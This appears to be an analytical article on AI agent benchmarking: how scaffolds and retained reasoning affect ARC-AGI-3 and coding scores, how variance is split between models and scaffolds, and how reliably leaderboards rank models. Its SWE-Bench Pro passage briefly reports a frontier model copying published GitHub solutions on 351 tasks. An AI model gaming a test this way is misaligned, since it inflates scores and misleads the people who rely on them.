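The settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%, a little under threefold, and OpenAI reports that output tokens fell to about a sixth. Comparing 38.3% with Sol's semi-private score of 7.8% makes the gain look nearly fivefold. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares 38.3% with Opus 5's 30.2%, but those scores come from different games and different scaffolds. If the settings had also multiplied Sol's semi-private score by 2.9, it would have been about 22%, still below Opus 5's. This is only a rough check, because the multiplier could differ on the semi-private games, but it shows that OpenAI's result doesn't establish that Sol was ahead.

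ARC Prize's documents conflict on which set is harder. Its paper describes the public games as easier, but its testing policy now describes them as harder. The scores available for two models support the paper. Opus 4.8 scored 4.9% on the public games and about 1.4% on the semi-private set, and Sol's official scores were also higher on the public games.

OpenAI changed both settings together, so its published scores don't show how much each one contributed. It reports that retaining the reasoning shortened Sol's thinking before each move and made its strategies more coherent, and that compaction then helped Sol preserve what it had learned over longer games. OpenAI also replaced the 175,000-character limit with a 175,000-token limit, which it considers similar because most of the text is grids in which each character takes one token.

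Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's complaint. The Decoder reports that he objected to scaffolds that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but not to general settings that any customer can turn on and that weren't designed for the benchmark. He acknowledged that using different settings for different developers creates a "potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if testers report the settings and costs clearly.

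Unequal test conditions may already have affected the official scores. The Decoder describes a dispute over whether ARC Prize tested Sol through an older type of interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, the two models would have had different kinds of memory even with the same simple scaffold.

### Scaffolds that know something about the games

Chollet distinguishes general memory from help that a person has designed for these particular games. ARC Prize itself released an extreme case of such help, a scaffold that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, with no contribution from the model.

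Most scaffolds are harder to classify. Before the launch, ARC Prize had researchers build scaffolds around three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33. It then tested them on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. A team at Duke University let the model write Python code to search and reorganise its record of past moves. With this scaffold, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a variant of the game TR87, compared with 0% in the official setup. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% both with the scaffold and in the official setup.

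Neither game was among the three the researchers had worked with, although The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* presents this as success on a known game and failure on an unfamiliar one. The scaffold carried over to one new game but not the other, so the example doesn't show that such scaffolds work only on games their designers have seen. It does support ARC Prize's more modest observation that results varied enormously between games even with the same model. The Duke scaffold's main tool was also fairly general, since searching a record of past actions would be useful far outside ARC-AGI-3.

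Developers have since reported their own high scores on the public games, using purpose-built scaffolds. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, lists 36.1% for Opus 4.6 in Arcgentica, where a coordinating agent delegates to subagents, and 95.5% for Opus 5 in Prime Agent. The same models scored 0.5% and 30.2% in ARC Prize's official semi-private tests, which use different games. Anyone can study the public games while building a scaffold, so the developers' scores can't distinguish a better way of playing unfamiliar games from preparation for familiar ones.

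Banwait's own work shows that a scaffold can perform much worse in a different setting. An adaptation of Prime Agent with an openly available model scored between 0.00 and 0.27 on the hidden competition games. It restarted levels more than 350 times across ten games without reaching a goal. The model, the games and the computing limits all differed from those behind the 95.5%, so the drop can't be attributed to unfamiliar games alone. Banwait then built a scaffold that, among other changes, converts each grid into a list of objects and their spatial relations. It scored 16.53. A person designed this representation for the model, which is the kind of help ARC Prize wants to exclude from its official scores.

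General tools don't guarantee a high score either. ARC Prize's own entry on its *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* adapted OpenClaw, an existing agent scaffold, and allowed memory and code tools. It scored 5.2% on the public games in May.

### What help should the test allow?

ARC Prize wants to measure how well a model handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for. A scaffold designer who has studied the games can build their understanding into the prompts and tools, so the score reflects the designer's intelligence as well as the model's. People can solve the games without this help, and ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent machine should be able to as well.

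This is a good reason to exclude Banwait's object lists from a test of the model, but it doesn't apply to retained reasoning, which contains only what the model itself has worked out while playing. ARC Prize also says it tries to give people and machines the same testing procedure. Human players remember their thoughts from one move to the next, so a setup that keeps the model's reasoning is closer to equal treatment than one that deletes it.

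OpenAI argues that its models learn in training to reason privately and to have that reasoning available later, and that ChatGPT and Codex work the same way. Discarding the reasoning therefore tests the model in a condition that OpenAI's own products avoid. Some outside developers and evaluators may still work this way, since OpenAI also advises developers in its post to move away from an older interface and says that other evaluators have dropped reasoning messages before. But for customers who follow OpenAI's advice, the official score in July was a poor guide to what Sol could do.

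The Standard scaffold lets every model keep whatever it needs in plain text, so the test measures note-taking together with learning the game. Keeping good notes is arguably part of being a capable agent, and Astra's score of 62.7% shows that a model can do a lot under these conditions. But a model trained to think privately and reply briefly starts at a disadvantage, as ARC Prize discovered when models returned only their moves.

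ARC Prize has also claimed that the input format isn't what limits models, because Opus 4.6 almost solved TR87 with the right scaffold. That result shows only that success is possible in the official format. OpenAI's experiment is better evidence, because Sol's score on the same games nearly tripled under different context settings. Banwait goes further and argues that the number grids are the main obstacle. In one trial on the first level of ls20, Gemini 3.1 Pro failed after 200 to 300 moves with raw numbers but finished in 12 to 24 with a picture. A single trial on one level can't show how much the format matters in general.

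The boundary between model and scaffold is also likely to move. ARC Prize expects developers to build the best general ideas from outside scaffolds into their products. It cites chain-of-thought reasoning, which outsiders first applied to GPT-3 and OpenAI later built into o1. If retained reasoning follows the same path, scores from tests that remove it will become a worse guide to the products people can buy. Testers who allow it, however, will have to rely on features that work differently at each developer and that outsiders can't fully inspect.

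### Reading 99.9%, 62.7% and 7.8%

Astra's 99.9% and Sol's 7.8% come from different scaffolds. Of the 92-point gap, 55 points remain when both models run in the Standard scaffold, and the other 37 come from giving Astra the adapter and choosing its best effort setting there. Comparing the models in the adapter would require Sol's adapter score on the semi-private games. Sol's 38.3% on the public set suggests that score would be well above 7.8%.

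Astra's reference score of 62.7% is the right one to compare with Sol's 7.8%, but the two models may have had different budgets. ARC Prize's policy limits a run to $10,000, but every Astra run in the table above cost more. After Opus 4.8 exceeded the limit in June, ARC Prize announced a fixed maximum cost per game. If Sol played under a tighter limit than Astra, the extra money may explain part of Astra's 55-point lead, but it is unlikely to explain most of a lead that large.

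The comparison with Opus 5 needs more care because ARC Prize had time to test that model only at high effort, where it scored 30.2%. Astra scored 54.8%, also at high effort. Developers define their own effort settings, so "high" may not mean the same amount of reasoning for both models, but Astra scored higher than Opus 5's 30.2% at both high and max.

The 99.9% score is strong evidence that Astra can learn these games efficiently when it keeps its own reasoning, since the games were not public and the adapter contained no strategy for them. It also suggests that lost context caused much of Astra's difficulty in the Standard scaffold. A developer using OpenAI's recommended settings could expect a score closer to 99.9% than to 62.7% on similar games, but the result doesn't measure ChatGPT or Codex, which have their own tools and instructions. ARC Prize now reports both scores side by side,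 and it declined to treat the higher one as proof of artificial general intelligence.

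## How much of a score comes from the scaffold

Astra scored 36 points higher on ARC-AGI-3 at its maximum effort setting when the scaffold kept its reasoning. Opus 4.5, by contrast, solved 384 coding issues in a 100-line scaffold and 388 in a much larger one. These comparisons each hold the model fixed, so they can't show whether the scaffold matters more than the choice of model.

To compare the effects of the model and the scaffold, researchers run every model in every scaffold on the same tasks, which is called a crossed design, and then estimate how much of the variation in scores comes from each. Two studies of coding agents that did this in 2026 seem to contradict each other. Zhang and colleagues report that scores varied 7.8 times as much between scaffolds as between models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) attributes 2.7% of the variation in its results to the model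 and only 0.3% to the scaffold. Part of the difference comes from how each team calculated its figures, and the rest from what it chose to test.

### Splitting the variation into parts

Call each combination of a model and a scaffold a cell. With a term for noise added to the earlier split, the score *y* of one run of model *M* in scaffold *H* is

*y* = μ + α<sub>*M*</sub> + β<sub>*H*</sub> + γ<sub>*MH*</sub> + ε

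where μ is the mean of the whole grid, α and β are the average effects of the model and the scaffold, γ is their interaction, and ε is the difference between one run and its cell's average. If every cell has the same number of runs, the variances of α, β, γ and ε add up exactly to the total variance of the scores.

The nine cells in Zhang and colleagues' experiment average 58.1%. The table breaks down each cell's difference from that mean, in percentage points.

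| | Minimal | Improved | Full | Model effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1, interaction | −0.7 | −1.6 | +2.3 | +0.1 |
| GPT-5.4, interaction | +0.9 | −0.4 | −0.6 | +0.9 |
| Kimi K2.6, interaction | −0.2 | +1.9 | −1.7 | −0.9 |
| Scaffold effect | −4.9 | −0.1 | +5.1 | |

For example, GPT-5.4's score in the "full" scaffold is 58.1 + 0.9 + 5.1 − 0.6 = 63.5. The variance of each part is the average of its squared effects. For the scaffold, this is (4.9² + 0.1² + 5.1²)/3, or about 16.7 squared points. The model's variance is 0.6 and the interaction's is 1.8. The two runs in each cell never differed by more than one point, so noise between runs adds 0.2. The scaffold therefore accounts for 87% of the variation in this grid, the interaction for 9%, the model for 3% and noise for 1%.

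### What the ratio of 7.8 counts

Zhang and colleagues calculate the variance of each model's three scores, which averages 18.5, and the variance of the three scores within each scaffold, which averages 2.4. Their figure of 7.8 is the ratio of these two averages, not the ratio of 16.7 to 0.6.

One model's scores vary between scaffolds for two reasons: some scaffolds are better on average, and some suit that model particularly well. The scores within one scaffold vary for the matching pair of reasons. The interaction therefore enters both sides of the ratio:

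- between scaffolds: 16.7 + 1.8 = 18.5
- between models: 0.6 + 1.8 = 2.4

Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) prove in *MedicalHarness* that this happens in any balanced grid. The numerator and denominator include the same interaction, so the ratio exceeds 1 exactly when the scaffold's own variance is larger than the model's. The size of the ratio is harder to interpret because it also depends on the interaction. Without the interaction, the ratio for this grid would be about 30. If the interaction were 50 squared points and nothing else changed, the ratio would fall to 1.3, although the scaffold's own effect would still be far larger than the model's.

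In another version of their thesis, Zhang and colleagues say that the scaffold and the interaction together outweigh the model. This credits the whole interaction to the scaffold, as Wang and colleagues also do when they add the two into a single "harness share". But the interaction describes how well a model and a scaffold match, so it could just as well be added to the model's share. Reporting it separately is clearer.

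### The opposite result on a larger test

SWE-Bench Pro V2 is a repaired version of a benchmark of long coding tasks. Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models on it in three scaffolds (mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode). They counted one attempt at each of 642 tasks and limited each attempt to 50 minutes. Pi and OpenCode add tools for reading, searching and editing files, but mini-SWE-agent does not.

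| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 |

GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 each scored about the same in all three scaffolds. Of the six pairwise comparisons between scaffolds for these two models, only one was statistically significant. In that comparison, Kimi K3 solved 17 tasks in OpenCode that it missed in Pi, and 6 in Pi that it missed in OpenCode. One such result in six tests could easily be chance. Inkling, however, scored 5.8 points lower in Pi than in mini-SWE-agent and 7.5 points lower than in OpenCode, and gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

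Dan and colleagues then split the variation in the outcomes of single attempts, each counted as solved or failed. The task explains 31.7% of it, the model 2.65%, the scaffold 0.29% and the interaction between model and scaffold 0.36%. The other 65% combines luck in individual runs with how well a particular system suits a particular task, because a single attempt isn't enough to separate the two.

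These percentages aren't comparable with Zhang and colleagues', who averaged over 100 tasks before calculating any variance. Averaging removes the differences between tasks and most of the luck, so the remaining parts become larger shares of a much smaller total. Both studies publish enough data to convert each one's results to the other's scale. Dan and colleagues' cell averages can go through the same calculation as the earlier grid, and Zhang and colleagues' variances can be divided by the total variance of a single outcome, which is *p*(1 − *p*) for an average success rate *p*.

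| | Zhang and colleagues | Dan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| *Share of variation between cell averages* | | |
| Model | 3% | 80% |
| Scaffold | 88% | 9% |
| Interaction | 9% | 11% |
| *Share of variation between single outcomes* | | |
| Model | 0.02% | 2.7% |
| Scaffold | 0.7% | 0.3% |

The scaffold explains less than 1% of the variation in single outcomes in both studies, although one of them reports that the scaffold dominates. A share this small can still matter in practice. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, where the share was 0.7%, changing the scaffold raised GLM-5.1's score by 13 points.

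Even on the same scale, the two studies still disagree. The scaffold accounts for 88% of the variation between averages in one study and 9% in the other.

### The choice of models

Zhang and colleagues limit their thesis to long tasks and models of comparable ability. They picked their three models because a public leaderboard gave them almost identical coding scores in April 2026 (45.4, 45.3 and 44.6), so model variance was likely to be small from the start. They defend this choice by arguing that close contests are the ones people use leaderboards to settle. That is reasonable, but it limits the result to close contests. They also acknowledge that leaderboard scores depend on scaffolds, so a leaderboard is an imperfect way to show that models are comparable.

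The ratio depends heavily on this choice. Suppose a fourth model scored 15 points below the average of the other models with each of the three scaffolds. The variance between models would rise from 0.6 to 43 squared points, the variance between scaffolds would stay at 16.7, and the ratio would fall from 7.8 to 0.4. A fourth model about 9 points behind the others would make the two variances equal.

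The reverse happens in Dan and colleagues' results if Inkling is left out. The same ratio, calculated from their cell averages, rises from 0.22 for all three models to 0.81 for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 alone. Most of the model's 80% share therefore comes from including Inkling, the weakest model. But the scaffold doesn't dominate even when only the two close models are compared.

Wang and colleagues tested more models. They ran five open-weight models in each of five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times per task, for 8,025 attempts in total. The scaffolds included Claude Code and Codex, which can work with other developers' models through a proxy program. The tasks covered calculating clinical risk scores, finding facts in long patient histories, processing clinical data and using hospital websites.

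| | Calculation | Long histories | Data processing | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 73.2% | 47.4% | 36.4% | 73.2% |
| Scaffold | 5.3% | 25.4% | 9.6% | 9.5% |
| Interaction | 9.5% | 14.4% | 14.1% | 9.4% |
| Variation between runs | 12.0% | 12.8% | 39.8% | 8.0% |
| Scaffold-to-model ratio, five models | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Scaffold-to-model ratio, three models | 0.82 | 1.45 | 0.45 | 0.19 |

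Averaged over the four kinds of task, the model accounts for 58% of the variation and the scaffold for 12%. The last two rows use the same ratio as Zhang and colleagues. With all five models, it stays below 1 for every kind of task. With only the three models that Wang and colleagues feature in their main results, it rises to 1.45 for long histories, which on its own would suggest that the scaffold matters more. But removing the other two models hardly changes the ratio for data processing or websites, so using fewer models doesn't always make the scaffold look more important.

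The choice of models can also affect how much variance the scaffold causes, because some models depend on their scaffold more than others. Epoch AI found that scaffolds have an especially large effect on weaker models. Inkling fits this pattern, since it was the weakest model in Dan and colleagues' experiment and by far the most sensitive to its scaffold. Zhang and colleagues' results don't clearly show the pattern, because GLM-5.1 gained the most from better scaffolding but ranked second of the three models on average.

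### The choice of scaffolds

Zhang and colleagues' "minimal" scaffold was deliberately bare and even accepted empty patches. According to their logs, agents in this scaffold often found a plausible fix but then ran out of steps, lost track of earlier findings or broke something else. Without this scaffold, the ratio falls from 7.8 to 3.3, so including it exaggerates the result, but the ratio is still well above 1.

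The other two scaffolds are extensions of the same design. The experiment therefore measures how much compression, retries and self-checks add to one simple agent, and is weak evidence of how much established products differ. Dan and colleagues compared three working agents from different developers, any of which a programmer might reasonably choose, so it isn't surprising that these differed less. But Dan and colleagues didn't test the scaffolds that model vendors build for their own models, such as Claude Code with an Anthropic model, so their 0.3% figure doesn't measure how much such a pairing gains or loses.

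Some of the largest published gaps are between general scaffolds and scaffolds built for the task. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. They began the project partly because earlier results were hard to compare. Earlier work had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks. Their own study tested models in each of two scaffolds on only three benchmarks. On two of these, they compared a scaffold built for the task with a "generalist" that used the same general tools and prompts everywhere.

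On SWE-bench Verified Mini, a 50-task version of the coding benchmark, the specialised SWE-Agent beat the generalist agent in 11 of 12 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues cite gaps from this project of 34 points for both GPT-5 (46% to 12%) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (68% to 34%), and nearly 48 points for o4-mini. Sonnet 4.5 isn't among the nine models in the published paper, so its figures probably come from the project's online leaderboard. Gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance, even with only 50 tasks. A model can score far lower in a scaffold that doesn't suit the work, but the choice between two good coding agents would probably matter much less.

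The specialised scaffold's advantage was less consistent on CORE-Bench Hard, where the scaffold scored higher in 9 of 12 comparisons. On the third benchmark, which tests web browsing, Kapoor and colleagues compared two specialised scaffolds. Claude models did better in one and OpenAI models in the other, so an average scaffold effect would partly hide the interaction between model and scaffold.

Epoch AI reports that changing the scaffold moves scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 for Kimi K2 Thinking. These are maximums, and testing more scaffolds can only raise them, so they don't estimate the typical effect. Zhang and colleagues also cite Epoch AI's remark that the scaffold has the biggest impact on overall performance. That remark compares the scaffold with other parts of the test setup, such as the grading and the computing environment. Epoch AI later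 says in the same article that the company hosting a model is the largest source of variation in results, but neither statement compares scaffolds with models.

Zhang and colleagues also cite a leaderboard for the original SWE-Bench Pro. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% in one standard scaffold, while Opus 4.5 rose from 45.9% to 55.4% in Claude Code. The 4.9-point range is narrow partly because it covers only the top six models, and Opus 4.5's gain may not come entirely from better problem-solving. While repairing the benchmark, Dan and colleagues found that a frontier model had copied published solutions from GitHub on 351 tasks, and that only 237 of those successes held up once they blocked access. There is no evidence that Opus 4.5 did this in Claude Code, but a scaffold with internet access could raise a model's score on the original benchmark without helping it program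 better.

Scaffolds can also differ in how reliably they deliver an answer. For the calculation and patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues compared scaffolds on the share of questions agents answered and on their scores for the questions that agents in every scaffold had answered. In eight of the ten combinations of model and task type, scores on these shared questions differed between scaffolds by only 2 to 6 points, while the share of questions answered differed by as much as 54 points. Agents running the model Qwen3.6 in the ZeroClaw scaffold reached the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculation tasks. Including one slow scaffold can therefore raise the share of score variance attributed to scaffolds, even if the model reasons equally well in all of them.

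At the extreme, a scaffold can handle so much of a task that the choice of model makes no difference. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (Yonghong Zhang, Motaali and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on collecting trade records and removing duplicates. In the standard scaffold, software handled the retries, the duplicates and the submission, and all seven models submitted identical data and scored 100%. When the models had to do this work themselves, four still scored 100%, one scored 40% and two scored zero. In a crossed analysis of these results, the model accounts for 37% of the variation, the scaffold for 26% and the interaction between them for 37%.

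### Task length and room for improvement

Zhang and colleagues expect scaffolds to matter most on long tasks, because an agent that takes many steps has more chances to lose information or to build on an uncorrected mistake. Wang and colleagues tested part of this idea by switching off individual features of a scaffold. They limited the model's input to about 65,000 tokens and removed the feature that summarises old messages. On the website tasks, Qwen3.6's message history exceeded the limit in 67 of 72 attempts, and its success rate fell by 39 points. On the shorter calculation tasks, its score rose by one point, which could be chance.

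Summaries matter when a task doesn't fit in the model's context window. But these windows are now large, and the scaffolds in Wang and colleagues' main experiment summarised anything in only 2–5% of attempts. The share of the variation explained by the scaffold didn't rise steadily with the length of the work. Most of the agents used far more tokens on the website tasks than on the patient histories, but the scaffold explained 9.5% of the variation on the websites and 25.4% on the histories.

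The two coding studies also fit the theory poorly. By SWE-bench's difficulty estimates, a person could fix 91 of Zhang and colleagues' 100 tasks in under an hour. SWE-Bench Pro is designed for longer tasks that often require changes to several files, yet the scaffold effect there was smaller. Newer models and better scaffolds could explain this, so length may still matter, but the result shows that long tasks alone aren't enough to make the scaffold dominate.

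The smaller effect might instead reflect a ceiling. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 solved at least 95.6% of the tasks in every scaffold, which left a better scaffold very little to improve. Dan and colleagues also report results for 51 hard tasks, where there is more room:

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Spread on hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 43 of 51 | 44 of 51 | 44 of 51 | 2 points |
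| Kimi K3 | 45 of 51 | 41 of 51 | 45 of 51 | 8 points |
| Inkling | 29 of 51 | 21 of 51 | 32 of 51 | 22 points |

The ceiling compressed the gaps between models as well as those between scaffolds. On the hard tasks, the model accounts for 88% of the variation between cell averages and the scaffold for 7%, close to their shares on the full set. Dan and colleagues chose these tasks partly because several kinds of model had failed them, which may exaggerate the differences between models. Still, the ceiling seems to explain why the spreads were small in points, but not why the model's share was so large.

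### Noise

The two runs in each of Zhang and colleagues' cells scored within a point of each other, so repeating the experiment on the same 100 tasks would probably give similar scores, though a different set of 100 tasks might not. Because both runs used the same tasks, the 200 attempts in a cell aren't independent, and the standard error of its score could be closer to 5 points than to the roughly 3.5 points that independent attempts would give.

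Some of this error cancels when we compare two cells, since an easy set of tasks raises both scores. The error that remains depends on how many tasks one system solves and the other doesn't. If two systems differ on 20 of the 100 tasks, the standard error of the gap between them is about 4.5 points. GLM-5.1's 13-point gain from "minimal" to "full" would be about three times that, so it is probably real. The largest gap between two models in the same scaffold is only 5 points.

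We therefore can't tell from the grid whether the three models differ at all, which makes the ratio of 7.8 unstable. Its denominator, the variance between models, is 2.4 squared points. Three equally good models, measured with independent errors of 3.5 points, would on average show a variance of about 8. Because the models were tested on the same tasks, the expected variance is lower than that by an unknown amount. The scaffold effect is large enough to be clear despite this uncertainty, but nine cells are too few to show whether it is 4 times or 40 times the model effect.

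Noise also weakens Zhang and colleagues' finding that the order of two models reversed in six of nine comparisons between scaffolds. Six is the maximum possible, because with three scaffolds and no ties, one model of each pair must lead in at least two scaffolds, which limits each of the three pairs to two reversals. If three equally good models finished in a random order in each scaffold, all six reversals would appear 47% of the time. The count is therefore what one would expect from models too close to rank, and it doesn't show that scaffolds favour particular models.

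A small test by Yonghong Zhang, Motaali and colleagues on τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, has the same problem. They ran three models in each of the four scaffolds that come with the benchmark, with one attempt at each of 15 tasks for every pairing of model and scaffold. Changing the scaffold moved one model's score by up to 26.7 points, which is four tasks. The scaffold explained 2.9% of the variation in the outcomes of individual attempts, and the model explained 0.8%. They conclude that the measuring method accounts for more of the variation than the property being measured.

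They caution that the noise is about as large as the spread and that only the order of the two percentages is meaningful. Even the order is doubtful, because if neither factor had any effect and all 180 outcomes were independent, chance alone would give the scaffold about 1.7% and the model 1.1%, since there are four scaffolds but only three models. One of the scaffolds may also be faulty. The test with three models included a scaffold called "few-shot", and Kapoor and colleagues dropped τ-bench's scaffold of that name from their own study after discovering that its worked examples included real tasks from the benchmark.

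Repeated runs help, but they don't make up for a small set of tasks. Wang and colleagues ran every task three times and looked for the best scaffold for each model on each kind of task. The 95% confidence interval for the best scaffold's lead over the runner-up excluded zero in only 2 of 20 cases.

### When the scaffold dominates

Whether the scaffold affects scores more than the model does depends on how much scores vary across the scaffolds and across the models being compared. For two models whose average scores differ by *d* points, the model variance is *d*²/4. Zhang and colleagues' scaffolds had a variance of 16.7, so scaffolds like theirs would account for more variance than any two models less than about 8 points apart. Dan and colleagues' scaffolds had a variance of only 1.6, so scaffolds like theirs would account for more only if the models were within about 2.5 points of each other.

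The claim that the scaffold matters more than the model is fair when it names the models, scaffolds and tasks, and when the scaffold effect is clearly larger than the noise. Zhang and colleagues' result meets this standard for three closely matched models in one agent design, with and without basic features. The gaps between generalist and specialised scaffolds are also large enough that a careless choice of scaffold could lower a score more than using a somewhat weaker model would. None of these studies supports the claim for agents in general. In the medical experiment, with five models and five scaffolds, the model mattered more than the scaffold on every kind of task.

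A team's starting point therefore matters more than any average share. A team that uses Inkling in Pi could gain 7.5 points by moving to OpenCode, or about 12 by keeping Pi and switching to GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3. A team already using Kimi K3 in OpenCode could not gain points by moving to any other combination in Dan and colleagues' grid.

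## Whether a ranking of models survives a change of scaffold

A new scaffold can change every model's score without changing the ranking. Suppose model P scores 60% and model Q scores 55%. If a new scaffold adds 10 points to each, P still leads by 5. If it adds 10 points to P and 18 to Q, Q leads by 3. The scaffold's average effect doesn't change the gap between the models, so their order can reverse only if the scaffold affects their scores differently, which is called an interaction between model and scaffold.

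A scaffold with almost no average effect can still change a ranking. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, tested six models on four safety benchmarks, directly and in three scaffolds, and found that the scaffold explained only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes. One benchmark measures sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On it, a scaffold that split each question among several model calls and merged the answers lowered Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8, a relative shift of 35.6 points. Without a scaffold, the best and worst of the six models were 38 points apart, so a shift that large between two models could reverse almost any lead.

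The reversals in Zhang and colleagues' grid could have been chance, and three models are too few to show how often rankings change. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) studied the question across many more models and benchmarks in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*.

### Signal for one claim, error for another

Hardy and colleagues use generalizability theory, a method that Cronbach and colleagues published in 1972 for judging behavioural measurements. It splits the variation in scores into parts, much like the crossed analyses in the previous section, then classifies each part as signal or error depending on the claim someone wants to make.

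Suppose a model does unusually well in Claude Code and only moderately well in other scaffolds. This advantage is signal for a company that will use Claude Code, because its staff will benefit from it. But it is error for someone who wants to know which model is stronger in general, because it would disappear in another scaffold. The table shows how each kind of variation counts for three claims, assuming that every model or system attempts the same tasks and that the models being ranked run in the same scaffolds.

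| Source of variation | Ranking models | Ranking systems | A model's exact score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | signal | signal | signal |
| Scaffold | cancels | signal | error |
| Model–scaffold interaction | error | signal | error |
| Task difficulty | cancels | cancels | error |
| Model–task interaction | error | error | error |
| Scaffold–task interaction | cancels | error | error |

Reliability is the signal variance divided by the sum of the signal and error variances. It runs from 0 to 1. For a ranking of models,

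reliability = σ²<sub>M</sub> / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MT</sub>/*n*<sub>T</sub> + σ²<sub>MH</sub>/*n*<sub>H</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>/(*n*<sub>T</sub>*n*<sub>H</sub>))

where

- σ²<sub>M</sub> is the variance between models, averaged over tasks and scaffolds
- σ²<sub>MT</sub> is the variance of the model–task interaction (some models suit some tasks)
- σ²<sub>MH</sub> is the variance of the model–scaffold interaction
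- σ²<sub>e</sub> is the residual, which combines luck in a single attempt with anything peculiar to one model in one scaffold on one task
- *n*<sub>T</sub> and *n*<sub>H</sub> are the numbers of tasks and scaffolds.

The variances are on the log-odds scale, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the chance of success. A log-odds of 0 is a 50% chance, and 1 is about 73%. On this scale, the standard statistical model for pass-or-fail outcomes fixes the residual variance at π²/3, or about 3.29.

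The formula omits the scaffold's own variance because a shift that all models share can't change their ranking. Adding tasks reduces the model–task term and the residual, but not the model–scaffold term, which shrinks only when the evaluator adds scaffolds.

To see how much this matters, take invented variances of 1 for models, 0.5 for the model–scaffold interaction, 1 for the model–task interaction and 3.29 for the residual. With 50 tasks in one scaffold, the reliability is

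1 / (1 + 1/50 + 0.5/1 + 3.29/50) = 1/1.586 = 0.63

The last column of the table gives the chance that the evaluation puts two randomly chosen models in the right order. If the true differences and the errors follow normal distributions, this chance is ½ + arcsin(√reliability)/π.

| Design | Attempts per model | Reliability | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 tasks, one scaffold | 50 | 0.63 | 79% |
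| 150 tasks, one scaffold | 150 | 0.65 | 80% |
| Unlimited tasks, one scaffold | – | 0.67 | 80% |
| 17 tasks, three scaffolds | 51 | 0.78 | 84% |
| 50 tasks, three scaffolds | 150 | 0.83 | 86% |

Tripling the number of tasks barely improves the ranking. Running a third of the tasks in each of three scaffolds takes almost the same number of attempts as the first design and gives a better ranking than unlimited tasks in one scaffold.

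For a ranking of whole systems, the scaffold and its interaction with the model move to the signal side:

reliability = (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>H</sub> + σ²<sub>MH</sub>) / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>H</sub> + σ²<sub>MH</sub> + (σ²<sub>MT</sub> + σ²<sub>HT</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>)/*n*<sub>T</sub>)

Here σ²<sub>H</sub> is the variance between scaffolds and σ²<sub>HT</sub> is the variance of the scaffold–task interaction. If these are 0.5 and 1 in the invented example, a 50-task benchmark ranks systems with a reliability of 0.95 but models with a reliability of only 0.63. Every error term in the system formula shrinks as tasks are added, so a benchmark with enough tasks can rank systems to any desired precision.

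### What the leaderboards can rank

Hardy and colleagues applied these formulas to 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. Their main results come from 29,923 of those runs, which cover 54 models and 13 scaffolds on the nine benchmarks of the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They count one network at two effort settings as two models. They use the other 13 benchmarks, which have only a few tasks each, to check one of the later results.

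| Benchmark | Systems | Models | Models, unlimited tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.89 |
| SciCode | 0.98 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 0.99 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| τ-bench Airline | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| USACO | 0.99 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GAIA | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| AssistantBench | 0.94 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 0.97 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

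System rankings have a reliability of at least 0.94 on every benchmark, while model rankings range from 0.15 to 0.84. By the conversion above, two random models would be ranked in the right order about 63% of the time on Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, and 87% of the time on CORE-Bench Hard. Adding unlimited tasks would raise the reliability of any model ranking by at most 0.10, and even then only CORE-Bench Hard and SciCode could exceed 0.75.

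Hardy and colleagues also estimate how well two scaffolds agree when the same models attempt the same tasks in both. They call this inter-scaffold reliability:

agreement = (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MT</sub>/*n*<sub>T</sub>) / (σ²<sub>M</sub> + σ²<sub>MT</sub>/*n*<sub>T</sub> + σ²<sub>MH</sub> + σ²<sub>e</sub>/*n*<sub>T</sub>)

The model–task term counts as signal here because both scaffolds use the same tasks, so a model's luck with the choice of tasks affects its score under both. Agreement ranges from 0.15 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard.

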